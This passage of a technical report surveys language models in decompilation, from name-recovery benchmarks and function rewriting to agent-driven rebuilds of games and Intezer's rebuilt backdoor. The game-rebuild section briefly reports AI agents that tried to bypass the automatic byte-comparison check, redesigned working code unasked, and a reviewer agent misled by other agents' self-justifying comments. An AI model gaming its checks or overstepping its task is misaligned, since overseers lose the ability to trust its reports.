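Most F1 scores were below 0.1, even with credit for synonyms. For variable names in 64-bit Intel and AMD binaries, the best model scored 0.21 on unoptimised code but only about 0.06 on optimised code. VarBERT showed no such drop in a separate test, but the two tests differ in data, scoring and how they match variables, so the reason is unclear. For types, where only exact matches counted, no model reached 0.06. The highest scores, about 0.38, were for function names in 32-bit Intel binaries.

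The models also did worse on output from a decompiler they had not trained on. On 500 functions from the built-in software of small devices, the best score for variable names was 0.20 with output from Ghidra, the decompiler used in training, and 0.04 with output from Hex-Rays.

The models failed partly because they didn't follow instructions. They left out names, gave several variables the same name, repeated Ghidra's placeholders or ran out of space before they answered. Won and colleagues excluded ChatGPT and other large commercial models, and the newest model they tested dates from 2025. REBENCH therefore gives an idea of what an analyst can expect from a mid-sized model on her own hardware, but not from the best models available today. She may need a local model if she can't send a confidential binary to another company.

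### Types can be tested by running the code

Running a program can show that a predicted type is wrong, though it can't show that a variable was called `fee`. *LOHRE* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes use of this by having a language model propose the layout of a structure, then running the function in an emulator with two inputs that differ in a single field.

In their example, a function searches a hash table, a structure for looking things up quickly. The model can't determine whether an eight-byte field holds a number or a pointer, which is the address of another structure. When the function is run, it finishes if the field holds an address but crashes if it holds a plain number, because it uses that number as an address. The field must therefore be a pointer. LOHRE stores this finding and reuses it for other functions that handle the same structure, including functions that never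 call one another.

The following table shows results on RealType, a collection of C programs, averaged over four optimisation levels. Names have to match exactly, so `readInput` is wrong if the original was `read_input`.

| System | Variable names | Variable types | Structure layouts | Layouts with all field names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOHRE | 31.5% | 56.4% | 57.9% | 16.7% |
| ReSym, as reproduced by another team | 26.1% | 32.4% | 23.4% | 4.3% |
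| Idioms | 18.6% | 34.6% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

Without the emulator, LOHRE recovered only 19.3% of the layouts. Its accuracy on variable names fell much less, from 31.5% to 26.1%. For names in a set of Windows services, accuracy fell further, from 30.6% to 12.4%, perhaps because the emulator shows which system functions receive a value.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Claude Code, a general programming agent, with the Claude Sonnet 4.6 model and the same analysis tools. On the most heavily optimised programs, it recovered 40.1% of the layouts, compared with 56.1% for LOHRE, but it was almost as good at variable names, scoring 27.2% to LOHRE's 29.1%. The systems in these comparisons use different underlying models, and some of the RealType programs may have been in the models' training data. LOHRE takes almost seven minutes per function on average, whereas Idioms takes about two seconds.

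LOHRE's last two scores mean that it finds the right layout for more than half of the structures but usually gets at least one field name wrong. For `charge_fee`, an emulator could confirm that a four-byte number starts at distance 16 and that the function subtracts from it, but not that the number is a balance.

### Minified JavaScript

Renaming is safest in JavaScript. Web developers minify their scripts so that they download faster, using a tool that removes comments and spaces and shortens names. The browser still receives source code, with its loops and conditionals intact, so a reader mostly lacks good names. A minified function might look like this:

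```js
function a(e,t){return e.filter(n=>n.price<=t)}
```

JSNice, a research system from the mid-2010s, used statistics from a large collection of open-source scripts to predict all the names in a script together, so that they would fit one another. Humanify, a newer open-source tool, asks a language model for the names but does not let it rewrite the script. Babel, a standard program for processing JavaScript, parses the script into a syntax tree and changes the names there. The result could be:

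```js
function filterByMaxPrice(products, maxPrice) {
  return products.filter(product => product.price <= maxPrice);
}
```

In a syntax tree, the tool can find exactly the places that refer to one variable. An ordinary search and replace would damage the script, because the letter `e` also occurs in `filter` and `price`, and other functions may have their own `e`. If the model proposes `item` for both `n` and `t`, the tool must also change one of the names. Otherwise the condition would become `item.price <= item`, which compares a product's price with the product itself.

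With these precautions, the renamed script behaves like the original, no matter how bad the model's suggestions are. The only exceptions are unusual scripts that depend on the names in their own code, for example by reading a function's name at runtime. Minifiers normally leave property names such as `price` unchanged, which gives the model useful clues.

Renaming a variable inside a decompiler also changes only the displayed text, not the binary. But the decompiled code may already contain errors, and better names don't correct them.

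### How a wrong name misleads

If the model had called the second argument `minPrice`, the script would work the same, but a reader would think it keeps the expensive products and drops the cheap ones. She could find the mistake by looking closely at `<=`, although a good name is meant to save her from checking every line.

In the DIRE paper, Lacomis and colleagues use a real function that opens a file to show how the two halves of their model complement each other. If the function's third argument is zero, it opens the file in the ordinary way. Otherwise it calls `open(*V1, 577, 384)`, where 384 means that only the file's owner may read or write it. The programmer named the function's third argument `is_private`, but DIRE suggested `create`.

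The name `create` is understandable because 577 includes an instruction to create the file if it doesn't exist. But the ordinary branch also creates a file when the program opens one for writing, and the argument controls who can read the file. An analyst checking whether the program leaves passwords where other users can see them might skip an argument called `create`, but if it were still called `V3`, she would have to work out what it did.

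Variables that the decompiler invents carry a similar risk. Lacomis and colleagues note that renaming `v1`, a temporary variable that holds `x + 5`, to `filename` would make the code harder to understand. VarBERT therefore also predicts whether each variable existed in the source code, and is right about 80% to 90% of the time.

### Comments and summaries

Language models can also write a comment for a decompiled function, or a longer summary of its purpose, arguments and result. They work from the recovered code and whatever else the tool supplies, such as the other functions that the code calls and any error messages left in the binary. If the tool has already replaced the placeholders with guessed names, the summary will probably repeat any wrong guesses as fact.

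For the stripped version of `charge_fee`, a good model might generate the comment "Finds the first entry in a linked list whose two number fields add up to at least `a2`, and subtracts `a2` from the first field." This is correct and very helpful to someone faced with raw offsets, but it is a new description. The programmer's comment was "Charge the first account that can cover the fee."

Researchers often score generated comments by their similarity to the original. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the words and short phrases that two texts share. Such a measure can rank comments in the wrong order, as these candidates for `charge_fee` show:

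- "Charge the first account that cannot cover the fee" has eight of its nine words in common with the original, and is false.
- "Deduct the amount from the earliest record with enough funds" is true, but shares only the word "the", twice.

Measures that compare meanings would score the second comment more fairly, but may still miss the "not" in the first. The original comment can also be a bad standard. Programmers use comments to explain a decision, refer to a bug report or warn colleagues about an exception, and they often forget to update them. An accurate summary of the code may therefore have little in common with the original comment.

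Jiang and colleagues instead asked ten practitioners, from beginners to senior reverse engineers, to rate ten of LOHRE's reports from 1 to 10 on five criteria. Average ratings were between 7.2 and 9.2, except for the descriptions of return values, which scored lower. LOHRE works these out from a single run, so it can miss other ways a function may end. The study was small and measured the practitioners' opinions of the reports. A stricter test would have them use a report to predict what the function does with a new input.

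### What the context cannot reveal

Nothing in `charge_fee`'s instructions identifies it as banking code. The same instructions could belong to a warehouse program that goes through a list of depots, adds the stock on the shelves to the stock in transit, and fills an order from the first depot with enough stock. A model given only the instructions could just as reasonably choose the names `stock` and `in_transit` as `balance` and `overdraft`. An error message elsewhere in the binary might show which names are right, as might the analyst's knowledge of where the program came from.

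Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues, in *DIRE and its Data* (2022), tested how much such outside knowledge helps. Certain names are typical of certain kinds of software. For example, `url` is more likely to appear near `http_request` than in code generally. When they gave DIRE a label for the kind of program, it predicted specialised names correctly 23% more often than the original version did. However, the label can only help with vocabulary that the model has learned. Won and colleagues' models had difficulty with names missing from their training data, such as `HAL_delay`, a function that many small devices use to pause.

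The programmer's reasons are even harder to recover. `charge_fee` takes the fee from the first account that can cover it, not the one with the largest balance. That could be the bank's policy, a shortcut or a mistake, and the compiled code would be the same in each case.

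## Language models that rewrite whole functions

Some language models rewrite the whole decompiled function, including its types, loops and conditions, rather than only suggesting names. This can remove the raw offsets and `goto` statements that make a decompiler's output hard to read, but it can also change what the function does.

### Starting from assembly or from pseudocode

Some of these models translate a function's assembly code into C without a conventional decompiler. Refinement models instead rewrite pseudocode from Ghidra or Hex-Rays. In *LLM4Decompile*, Tan, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds, starting from a language model that could already write code.

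For training data, they compiled millions of C functions at four levels of optimisation and paired each result with its source. The model reads the assembly or pseudocode, x, and predicts the source one token at a time. Training minimises

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

where yₜ is token number t of the programmer's source. A correct token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The formula therefore rewards resemblance to the original text. A wrong variable in a calculation may cost no more than a harmless change of name, and nothing in this training runs the code.

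Researchers usually judge the results by two measures. The recompilation rate is the share of rewritten functions that compile. The re-execution rate is the share that compile and also produce the expected output for every test input. The table shows re-execution rates for C versions of the 164 short programming exercises in HumanEval, averaged over the four optimisation levels.

| Method | Input | Passes the tests |
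|---|---|---|
| Ghidra alone | Binary | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o | Assembly | 16.0% |
| LLM4Decompile, 6.7 billion weights | Assembly | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o | Ghidra's pseudocode | 35.2% |
| LLM4Decompile, 6.7 billion weights | Ghidra's pseudocode | 52.7% |

On ExeBench, a collection of functions from real projects, the assembly model passed only 18.0%. The refinement model's score on the exercises also fell, to between 5% and 12%, when an obfuscator had tangled their control flow.

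The score for Ghidra alone should be treated with caution. Liu and colleagues measured 81% for Ghidra on the same exercises using their test framework Decompile-Diverge, which appeared in September 2026. Such a large gap probably comes from the test set-up, such as the headers and declarations that the testers add before compiling.

Pseudocode seems to be a better input than assembly. In October 2026, Kohli and colleagues tested eight configurations of published systems on 45,000 binaries, made by compiling 500 ExeBench functions for nine kinds of processor. LLM4Decompile passed the tests for 26% of the binaries when it started from Ghidra's pseudocode and 5% when it started from assembly. Its training data came from one processor family. Assembly differs considerably between families, whereas Ghidra's pseudocode looks much the same for all of them.

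### Structure first, names second

*SK2Decompile* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models. The first turns Hex-Rays pseudocode into a "skeleton", the source code with a numbered placeholder for every name the programmer chose. In the skeleton of `charge_fee`, the line `a->balance -= fee` would become `var1->field1 -= var2`. The second model reads the skeleton and supplies the names.

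If u is the pseudocode, i a skeleton and s the source, the method assumes that

P(s | u) ≈ Σᵢ P(s | i) · P(i | u)

Once the skeleton exists, the pseudocode adds almost nothing that helps with naming. But the second model can't check the skeleton against the pseudocode, so it is unlikely to detect the first model's mistakes.

After ordinary training, both models go through reinforcement learning, which favours the outputs that earn a higher reward. The reward for a skeleton is

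- 0 if it does not compile
- 1 + |G ∩ R| / |G ∪ R| if it does

where G is the set of placeholders in the generated skeleton and R the set in the correct one. The fraction is the number of placeholders the two sets share, divided by the number that occur in either. A skeleton that compiles therefore earns between 1 and 2. For the naming model, the reward is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the generated code and the original source, so `size` in place of `length` should cost little.

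Neither reward depends on running the function. Tan and colleagues considered unit tests, but judged that writing them for real programs and recreating the environments those programs need would be too complex and costly.

SK2Decompile passed the tests for 69.0% of the HumanEval exercises and 59.6% of MBPP, another set of short exercises. A model trained on the same data to do everything in one step scored 54.9% and 47.5%. Dividing the task raised these scores to 63.8% and 52.8%, and the rewards produced the rest of the gain. The paper mainly compares SK2Decompile with other language models. When Liu and colleagues ran the HumanEval exercises themselves, SK2Decompile passed 50% and the unmodified output of Hex-Rays passed 86%.

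### A wrong function that passes ten tests

One of the ExeBench functions, `decode6`, converts a position number `v` into a column and a row of a grid. It fills the grid in vertical bands six columns wide, and the last band takes the columns that remain. Without its declarations, the original reads:

```c
D = 6;
col = v / (height * 6);
maxcol = (width - 4) / 6;
if (col >= maxcol) {
    col = maxcol;
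    D = width - maxcol * 6;
}
w = v - col * height * 6;
*x = col * 6 + w % D;
*y = height - 1 - w / D;
```

In C, dividing whole numbers drops the remainder, and `%` returns it. For position 100 in a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, a full band holds 6 × 8 = 48 cells, so `col` is 100 / 48 = 2. `maxcol` is also 12 / 6 = 2, so the position is in the last band and `D` becomes 16 − 12 = 4. The two full bands hold 96 cells, so `w` is 100 − 96 = 4. The column is 12 + 0 = 12 and the row is 7 − 1 = 6.

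SK2Decompile's version calls the three inputs `i`, `n` and `m`:

```c
r = 6;
k = i / (m * r);
l = (n - 4) / r;
if (k >= l) {
    k = l;
    r = n - l * r;
}
*x = (i - k * m * r) % r + k * r;
*y = m - 1 - (i - k * m * r) / r;
```

Here `r` stands for both the fixed width of a full band, 6, and the width of the current band, which the original keeps in `D`. For the same input, the `if` block changes `r` to 4. The last two lines need 6 but use 4, so they count 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 cells before the last band instead of 96, which leaves 36. The column comes out as 0 + 8 = 8 and the row as 7 − 9 = −2, which is outside the grid.

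This version compiles, and it passes all ten tests that come with the function because none of them reaches the last band. It gave the same result as the original on 70 of 100 inputs that Liu and colleagues generated.

SK2Decompile's reward for structure would barely penalize the mistake. The correct skeleton has ten placeholders, nine for variables and one for the function. The faulty one has nine of those ten, so it would score 1 + 9/10 = 1.9 out of 2. A correct version that omitted `w` and wrote out its formula twice would also score 1.9.

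LLM4Decompile also produced a faulty version that passed the ten tests. To check whether a position is in the last band, this version multiplies where the original divides. The two checks are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic. But for a grid with ten billion columns and a billion rows, the product is too large for a signed 64-bit number and wraps round to a negative one, so the function places position 0 in the last band. This version agreed with the original on 66 of the 100 inputs. Nobody is likely to need such a large grid, so the error matters less in practice than a row of −2 in a small one, although attackers exploit overflows of this kind. The output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays matched the original on all 100 inputs.

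### How Decompile-Diverge finds the difference

Decompile-Diverge generates its own inputs and takes the expected results from the original function, so nobody has to write either. It works in four steps.

1. The framework writes a driver, a small program that turns raw bytes into arguments of the right types and calls the function. For `decode6`, the driver has to produce three numbers and provide two places in memory for the results.
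2. A fuzzer runs the original function through the driver for several minutes, varying the bytes to reach as much of the code as possible. It finishes before any recovered version is tried, so the choice of inputs does not depend on their mistakes.
3. The framework puts each recovered version in the original's place and replays the same inputs. One build detects illegal memory accesses, crashes and endless loops. A second compares the return value, the bytes the function wrote and the program's global variables.
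4. A version counts as matched if it agrees with the original on every input, and as divergent if it differs on even one.

Abusabha and Hwang point out that checking only return values can miss side effects, so the comparison has to go beyond them. `decode6` is an extreme case because it returns nothing and writes its results to memory. A check of its return value would accept any version that finished.

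Some differences will have gone unnoticed, so the matched rate is an upper bound on how often the code is faithful, and the rate of divergence is a lower bound on how often it is not. On average, the inputs exercised 82% of the branches in functions from GitHub and 74% in functions with known vulnerabilities. The framework also ignores differences that remain only in the stack or the heap, two areas of working memory.

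The results also exclude functions with arguments that the fuzzer cannot construct, such as multi-dimensional arrays and function pointers, except for seven GitHub functions whose drivers Liu and colleagues wrote by hand. After they also removed functions that do not compile with the memory checks, 3,089 functions remained.

### More code compiles, less of it matches

Across three public collections that come with tests, 12,133 recovered functions passed all their tests, but 4.9% of these still behaved differently from the original. In 77% of those cases, the function gave a different result without crashing. The highest rate was 13%, for the HumanEval output of Nova, a model that translates assembly. Among functions that passed the ExeBench tests, the rate was about 5% for the conventional decompiler Hex-Rays, 6% for SK2Decompile and 8% for LLM4Decompile.

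The differences are much larger for 291 functions from libraries on GitHub. The table includes GLM-5.2, a general-purpose language model, and DeGPT, a system that makes small edits to Ghidra's output. DeGPT is used here with a newer model from the Qwen family.

| System | Input | Compiles | Matches the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra alone | Binary | 75% | 74% |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra | 90% | 62% |
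| DeGPT with Qwen | Ghidra | 74% | 69% |
| Hex-Rays alone | Binary | 81% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2 | Hex-Rays | 80% | 71% |
| SK2Decompile | Hex-Rays | 41% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | Assembly | 41% | 28% |
| Nova | Assembly | 11% | 3% |

LLM4Decompile has the highest recompilation rate in the table, but it lowers the share of functions that behave like the original from 74% in Ghidra's output to 62%. Nearly a third of its functions that compile behave differently from the original, while almost all of Ghidra's that compile behave the same. LLM4Decompile's rewriting fixed 42 functions that didn't match the original in Ghidra's version, but broke 77 that did.

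Liu and colleagues also tested 287 functions with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, using inputs that make the original crash. LLM4Decompile's output compiled for 183 of them, and in 25 of these the crash had disappeared. When GLM-5.2 worked from assembly, the crash disappeared in 11 of 66. It disappeared in three cases with Hex-Rays and in none with Ghidra. A vulnerability may depend on a number type that is too small or a missing check. If the model writes the usual type or adds the usual check, an analyst who searches the rewritten code won't find the vulnerability, even though it is still in the original program.

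Rewriting also did better on these functions. LLM4Decompile matched the original for 38% of them, compared with 27% for Ghidra. Most of Ghidra's output did not compile because the functions use many types specific to their projects.

### Visible unknowns and plausible inventions

When Ghidra cannot determine a type, it prints a marker such as `undefined4`, which means four bytes of unknown type. Like a placeholder name, the marker shows that information is missing, but it may also stop the code from compiling. In these tests, 43% of Ghidra's compilation failures involved such markers. LLM4Decompile and SK2Decompile each replaced about 98% of them.

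To replace `*(int *)(a1 + 16)` in `charge_fee` with a named field, a model has to define a structure. It might write:

```c
struct account {
    char *name;
    int balance;
    int overdraft;
    struct account *next;
};
```

The invented definition puts `balance` in the wrong place, though it looks reasonable. The original structure stores the name itself in 16 bytes, whereas `char *name` stores only the name's address, which takes up eight. `balance` therefore starts 8 bytes into the invented structure instead of 16. Given a real account record, the rewritten function would read part of the customer's name as her balance. The decompiler's version is uglier, but it shows the correct distance of 16 bytes.

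Liu and colleagues checked how common such inventions are by looking for fields, types and called functions whose names occur in neither the pseudocode nor the original source. Among GitHub functions that compiled, 53% of those with an invented name diverged, compared with 20% of those without one. The difference remained among functions of similar length. The inventions may not cause the errors, though, since a difficult function could lead to both.

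In a manual check of 60 outputs, only 12% of the new names were invented outright, referring to something that did not exist. The rest were new names or substitutes for something real, most often a standard library function in place of the project's own macro or wrapper. Such a substitute can be close to the original but behave differently in unusual cases.

DeGPT with Qwen was more conservative. It removed only 16% of the leftovers and rarely introduced its own names, and only 5% of its GitHub functions diverged. But its output stays close to Ghidra's and keeps most of the gaps.

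### Repair guided by running the code

An analyst without the source code can still run the original binary. Several groups therefore have a language model rewrite the code, then compare the rewrite's behaviour with the binary's and send any differences back to the model for correction.

*PCodeTrans* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2026) rewrites one function at a time. It takes type definitions and declarations from Hex-Rays so that the model doesn't have to invent them, and returns compiler errors to the model until the function compiles. It then starts the original program and overwrites the beginning of the old function in memory with a jump to the new one. The new function uses the original program's global variables and other functions, so any change in behaviour should come from the new code.

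The system next runs the program's own test suite. If a test fails and the memory checks find nothing, the system runs both versions again, stops them at corresponding lines and compares their variables. For `decode6`, this would show that the variables match up to the end of the `if` block and differ after the next calculation. The model gets this information and up to three attempts to repair the code.

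Cui and colleagues tested the system on Coreutils and Binutils, two collections of standard command-line tools. With unstripped binaries, every function compiled, and 99.55% of the Coreutils functions and 99.89% of the Binutils functions passed all the tests. With stripped binaries, the pass rate was still over 96%, whereas DeGPT and SK2Decompile reached 48% at most.

These rates depend on what the test suites cover, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge, because a function can't fail a test that never calls it. The system repaired 77% of the faults the tests exposed in the Coreutils functions. Together with the final rate, this suggests that the tests had found faults in only about 2% of these functions before the repairs. The rest either worked already or had faults that the tests missed.

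Huang, Liu and Chi (2026), in *Recompilation Is Not Enough*, repaired whole Coreutils programs. Of 104 programs, 91 compiled and passed the chosen tests, 9 did not compile within the allowed attempts, and 4 compiled but failed the tests. One program compiled and passed a quick check of its basic functions but passed only two of its five official tests. Two more rounds of repair fixed it.

The same tests guided these repairs and determined whether a program passed. Huang and colleagues checked for code written to recognise particular tests, but a repair can still match the tests better than it matches the original program. Coreutils is also a well-known open-source project, so its source code may have been in the models' training data.

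Test-guided repair would not have corrected `decode6`, because the faulty version passes all ten tests. SymDec, the system in *Revisiting Re-executability* (2026), therefore finds its own inputs by representing the computations of both binaries as formulas and searching for inputs that would give different results. It runs both binaries on these inputs to confirm the difference before reporting it to the model. On 120 functions, each compiled in eight ways, this feedback raised the average pass rate on conventional tests from 90.1% to 93.3%. These tests can miss the errors that SymDec is designed to find, so the figures may understate the improvement.

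A tool that uses feedback also had the highest pass rate in the comparison by Kohli and colleagues. Agent4Decompile, which sends compiler errors and failed tests back to the model, passed the tests for 58% of the binaries, followed by FidelityGPT with 35% and SK2Decompile with 33%. But Agent4Decompile's code was barely more readable than Ghidra's, by a measure that combines 31 properties of the text, while FidelityGPT's was much more readable. In a separate experiment with a general-purpose model, one round of compiler feedback increased the number of passing functions by about a quarter. It also cut the gain in readability by 18%, because the model added defensive code to get its output to compile.

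Kohli and colleagues found another weakness in recompilation rates. A function may compile by itself but take the wrong number or types of arguments, so the rest of the program cannot call it. When they asked a model to recover C++ and Rust programs in their original languages, this happened in 80% to 88% of cases, even after a round of compiler feedback. They recommend compiling each function together with code that calls it. Their re-execution rates still come from fixed sets of inputs and outputs, so the 58% may include faulty functions like `decode6`.

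## Rebuilding whole programs with AI agents

A large program has thousands of functions, whose types, structures and arguments must be consistent with each other. Writing tests for each one would take a very long time, and a faulty function like `decode6` could still pass. People who reconstruct old video games often use byte matching instead, because it needs no test inputs. Since 2025, some of them have given much of the work to AI agents, language models that can run programs, read the results and try again without a person prompting every step.

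### How byte matching works

Chris Lewis's *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* explains the method using the racing game Snowboard Kids 2. GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes a similar project for Klonoa: Empire of Dreams, a 2001 Game Boy Advance game. The work goes roughly as follows.

1. Find the compiler. The bytes can only be relied on to match if the compiler, its version and its settings are the same. Lewis inferred from patterns in the instructions that his game's developers probably used GCC 2.7.2. Klonoa's release date ruled out two popular compilers that came out later.
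2. Divide the executable into functions. A first tool found 93 functions in Klonoa, Ghidra found about 300 more, and an AI agent helped bring the total to 663. If a boundary is in the wrong place, one piece runs on into the next and no ordinary C function will match it.
3. Write C for one function and leave the others as assembly, so that the whole game can still be built.
4. Compile the C and compare it with the original. The instructions must be the same, in the same order and with the same registers. Addresses may differ, but each call and each reference to data must lead to the same target.
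5. If anything else differs, change the C and compile it again.

In one of Lewis's examples, eleven instructions match a C function like this one, shown here with shorter names:

```c
void sub_800B0858(short *a1)
{
    if (*a1 < 4)
        sub_80057564(4);
    else
        sub_80057564(*a1);
}
```

The function reads a number, replaces it with 4 if it is lower, and passes the result to another function. The byte match confirms this behavior for every possible input, but it doesn't show why the minimum is 4. Someone could name the function `setVolume` or `setLapCount` and add a comment justifying the name, and the bytes would still match.

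Byte matching would have caught the errors in the rewritten functions above. The faulty `decode6` compiles to different instructions, and the invented account structure puts `balance` in the wrong place, which changes a number inside an instruction. But byte matching would miss a wrong definition that has the right layout. For example, `charge_fee` never uses the first 16 bytes of an account, so a reader could declare them as four numbers instead of a customer's name and still get a match.

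Someone could even get a match by pasting the original instructions into a C file. Lewis therefore tries to write what a developer of the time might have written. A sensible version of one function also makes the next easier to match, because functions from the same game tend to share structures and helper functions.

### A shooter rebuilt in three months

In October 2026, the developer Maurice Heumann reported that AI agents had rebuilt the 2009 game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 in C++. The project took three months, according to *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* in Tom's Hardware. The agents ran in Claude Code and Codex, programming tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and used the Hex-Rays decompiler to read the game.

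Heumann started with three agents that wrote code and a fourth that reviewed it. After a month they had covered about 80% of the functions, and the game could start, show its menu and load maps, according to IT之家's *3 个月、超 5000 亿词元*. The code was very readable, but Heumann called it "semantically wrong". Functions had the wrong arguments, structures had the wrong layout, and the agents had invented some logic and omitted some. They had also redesigned things that worked, including a settings lookup, which became far slower. Trying to save this code took longer than starting again would have.

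The reviewing agent had no objective standard for accepting or rejecting a change, and its decisions were influenced by the comments other agents wrote to justify their work. Heumann compares this to prompt injection, where text a model reads acts on it like an instruction. The team eventually removed all comments from the source, which he says helped a lot. This seems to be his impression, not the result of a controlled comparison, but the explanation is plausible because a confident reason for a wrong change is likely to mislead a model as well as a person.

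After the first month, Heumann added an automatic byte comparison using the original compiler. A script marked each function as passed or failed and later rechecked those that passed. Heumann and Lewis both had to protect the check from agents that tried to bypass it.

Almost two months later, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched. Heumann believes the other 16% also behave correctly. IT之家 reports that they don't match because of how the linker works or because some compiler output varies between builds. Such differences would be harmless, but without a match, there is only Heumann's judgement that these functions behave correctly. He says the game runs flawlessly, but outsiders can't check because he is keeping the code private for copyright reasons.

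Heumann estimates that the project used 600 to 700 billion tokens. He puts the cost at about €1,200 with flat-rate subscriptions, or $200,000 to $250,000 at the companies' per-token prices. The comparison also made cheaper models useful. Before he introduced it, Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's Luna had produced extremely bad code. Towards the end, 14 of the 16 main agents ran Luna and two ran the more capable Claude Opus 5.5.

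The project provides little evidence of how well agents can guess names. PlayGround.ru's *Разработчик декомпилирует оригинальную Call of Duty* reports that Heumann took function names from public databases, an early Xbox 360 version of the game and Mac versions that still had their debugging information. Analysts rarely have such sources for an unfamiliar stripped binary.

### Snowboard Kids 2 stalls, then finishes

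Lewis began his project in September 2024. At first he chose each function himself and used agents as assistants when he got stuck. Late in 2025 he let Claude Opus 4.5 work through the functions unattended, starting with those a statistical model rated easiest. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis reports making more progress in three weeks this way than in the previous three months. He expected Claude to be able to decompile about 79% of the functions.

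The share of matched code rose quickly from about 25% to 58%, then slowed. Lewis sped up progress again by choosing functions that resembled ones already matched, so the model could use the finished C as a guide. In *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, Lewis recounts that progress levelled off near 75% in January 2026, with 157 functions left. Claude more or less gave up on functions of over 1,000 instructions. It also had trouble with graphics code and with vector and matrix calculations. One function that computes an inverse square root is only 86 instructions long, but neither Claude nor Lewis could match it for months.

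Ugly code contributed to the problem. Many of the early matches were poor guides for similar functions because they used awkward temporary variables or calculated addresses by hand where the programmer had probably used an array. Lewis had also given Claude a permuter, a program that tries many small random changes to the C to find a match. It introduced strange constructions that made the bytes match more closely without making the C more like the original source. Claude took these for clues and built on them, much as Heumann's reviewer relied on the other agents' comments. Lewis removed the permuter and had Claude clean up the matched functions one at a time.

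Every function had a matching C version by 30 May 2026, when Latent Space's *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* (2026) reported this. Codex 5.5 at its highest reasoning setting seemed to be the most effective model for the last ten functions. But Lewis says in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* that other hobbyists mattered more than any model, by answering questions, explaining tools and decompiling functions themselves. Newer models and human help arrived together, so it isn't clear how much of the final quarter the models could have done alone. Lewis has since announced that the first Snowboard Kids game took only 84 days to decompile.

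Even with a full match, the game is still not fully understood. Many functions still have generated names, many structures need tidying, and a few places contain assembly instructions only to make the bytes match. Lewis wrote earlier that ugly matches offer little advantage over the original assembly to someone who wants to understand or change a game.

### Klonoa and names tested by playing

The Klonoa project had matched 51% of the game's code, measured in bytes, by the second half of 2026. Its developer uses Claude Code for most of the work. Klonoa's functions are unusually large, and the developer expects the remaining half to be harder.

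In an earlier benchmark, GambiConf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?*, the developer tried Claude Sonnet 4.6 and some conventional tools on 60 functions from two other games. Each function got three runs with up to 12 attempts by the model. On average 74% matched, and 12 functions failed in every run. 53 of the 60 functions had the same result in all three runs, so running the model again would not have helped much.

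For Klonoa, a contributor had Claude Code name functions from their assembly before anyone had decompiled them. To improve on such guesses, the developer built an emulator that an agent can control. The agent plays the game, watches a location in memory and proposes a name for it based on when the value changes. Byte matching cannot provide this kind of evidence, although the agent still has to interpret what it sees.

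In one early attempt, the agent correctly identified a number that goes down when Klonoa, the main character, takes damage. It then explained that Klonoa drops a "dream stone" when hit, apparently by analogy with Sonic the Hedgehog, who drops rings. That explanation was wrong, and a variable named after it would have misled everyone who read the code later. The agent also mistook a black screen for the start of a new area when Klonoa had just died. It did better once the developer gave it recordings of how to play, and it later found a hidden minigame that had apparently gone unnoticed for 25 years.

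The developer finds the agents' comments far too long and says the code still needs cleaning up. He also worries about "cognitive debt", meaning the code grows faster than his understanding of it. Another contributor's handwritten functions are much cleaner, and the developer uses them as examples for Claude.

| | Modern Warfare 2 | Snowboard Kids 2 | Klonoa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Sonnet 5, then mostly Luna | Claude Opus 4.5, GLM, Codex 5.5 | Claude Code |
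| Reported | October 2026 | May 2026 | Second half of 2026 |
| Matched | 83% of functions | All functions | 51% of code bytes |
| Names | Mostly from databases and other versions of the game | Many still generated | Guessed, some tested in an emulator |

Similar projects have become common. Tom's Hardware's *Why native PC ports of console games are suddenly everywhere* counts dozens of console games that people have ported to PCs within a few months with help from AI agents. It describes byte comparison as the safeguard against invented code. Byte comparison works best for old games because their compilers are still available and hobbyists know them well.

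### Intezer's rebuilds of Slack, Finder and a backdoor

In November 2026 the security vendor Intezer published three rebuilds that did not rely on byte matching. Its researchers had agents reconstruct Slack, a workplace messaging program; Finder, Apple's file manager; and TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor, which gives an attacker hidden access to a computer. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* lists Intezer's conditions. The source had to be readable enough to maintain and clean enough to compare with a person's work. It had to compile using only code the agents had written, with no bundled third-party libraries, and behave exactly like the original.

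The published measurements cover the backdoor, which Intezer considered the hardest of the three. Codex, using GPT-5.6 Sol, directed the work, and a second model, Kimi K3, filled three supporting roles. They produced about 3,100 lines of source code.

| | Original backdoor | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 291,840 bytes | 296,960 bytes |
| Functions | 1,041 | 1,072 |
| Imported functions and other symbols | Same | Same |

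BinDiff, a tool that compares the structure of two binaries, found counterparts for 1,034 of the original functions and rated the binaries 92.8% similar. Intezer describes this as "a statement about shape". Two functions can have the same branches and calls but calculate different things. The faulty `decode6` has the same single `if` as the original and differs mainly in which value it uses afterwards, so a structural comparison might well match them.

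Intezer checked behaviour separately by comparing each rebuilt function with its original in Binary Ninja's intermediate language. This is a closer comparison, but Help Net Security doesn't report how many functions passed. The backdoor's source isn't public, so Intezer also had no original names or comments to check the new ones against.

Slack posed different problems. Its client is minified JavaScript with more than 500,000 functions, most of them from third-party libraries that Claude had to identify. Its server runs on the company's own computers and can't be downloaded, so the agents wrote a replacement based on Slack's documentation and the messages that the real client exchanges with the server. The rebuilt program worked well enough for the researchers to add a feature that completes the user's sentences with a small language model. This is good evidence that they could navigate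 the code, but weaker evidence that the copy is faithful, because a replacement server can work with the rebuilt client without behaving like the real one.

The rebuilt Finder remained incomplete, with gaps in how it handled files stored only online, displayed synchronisation status and performed actions that depend on other parts of macOS. Intezer did not publish how long any of the rebuilds took or what they cost.

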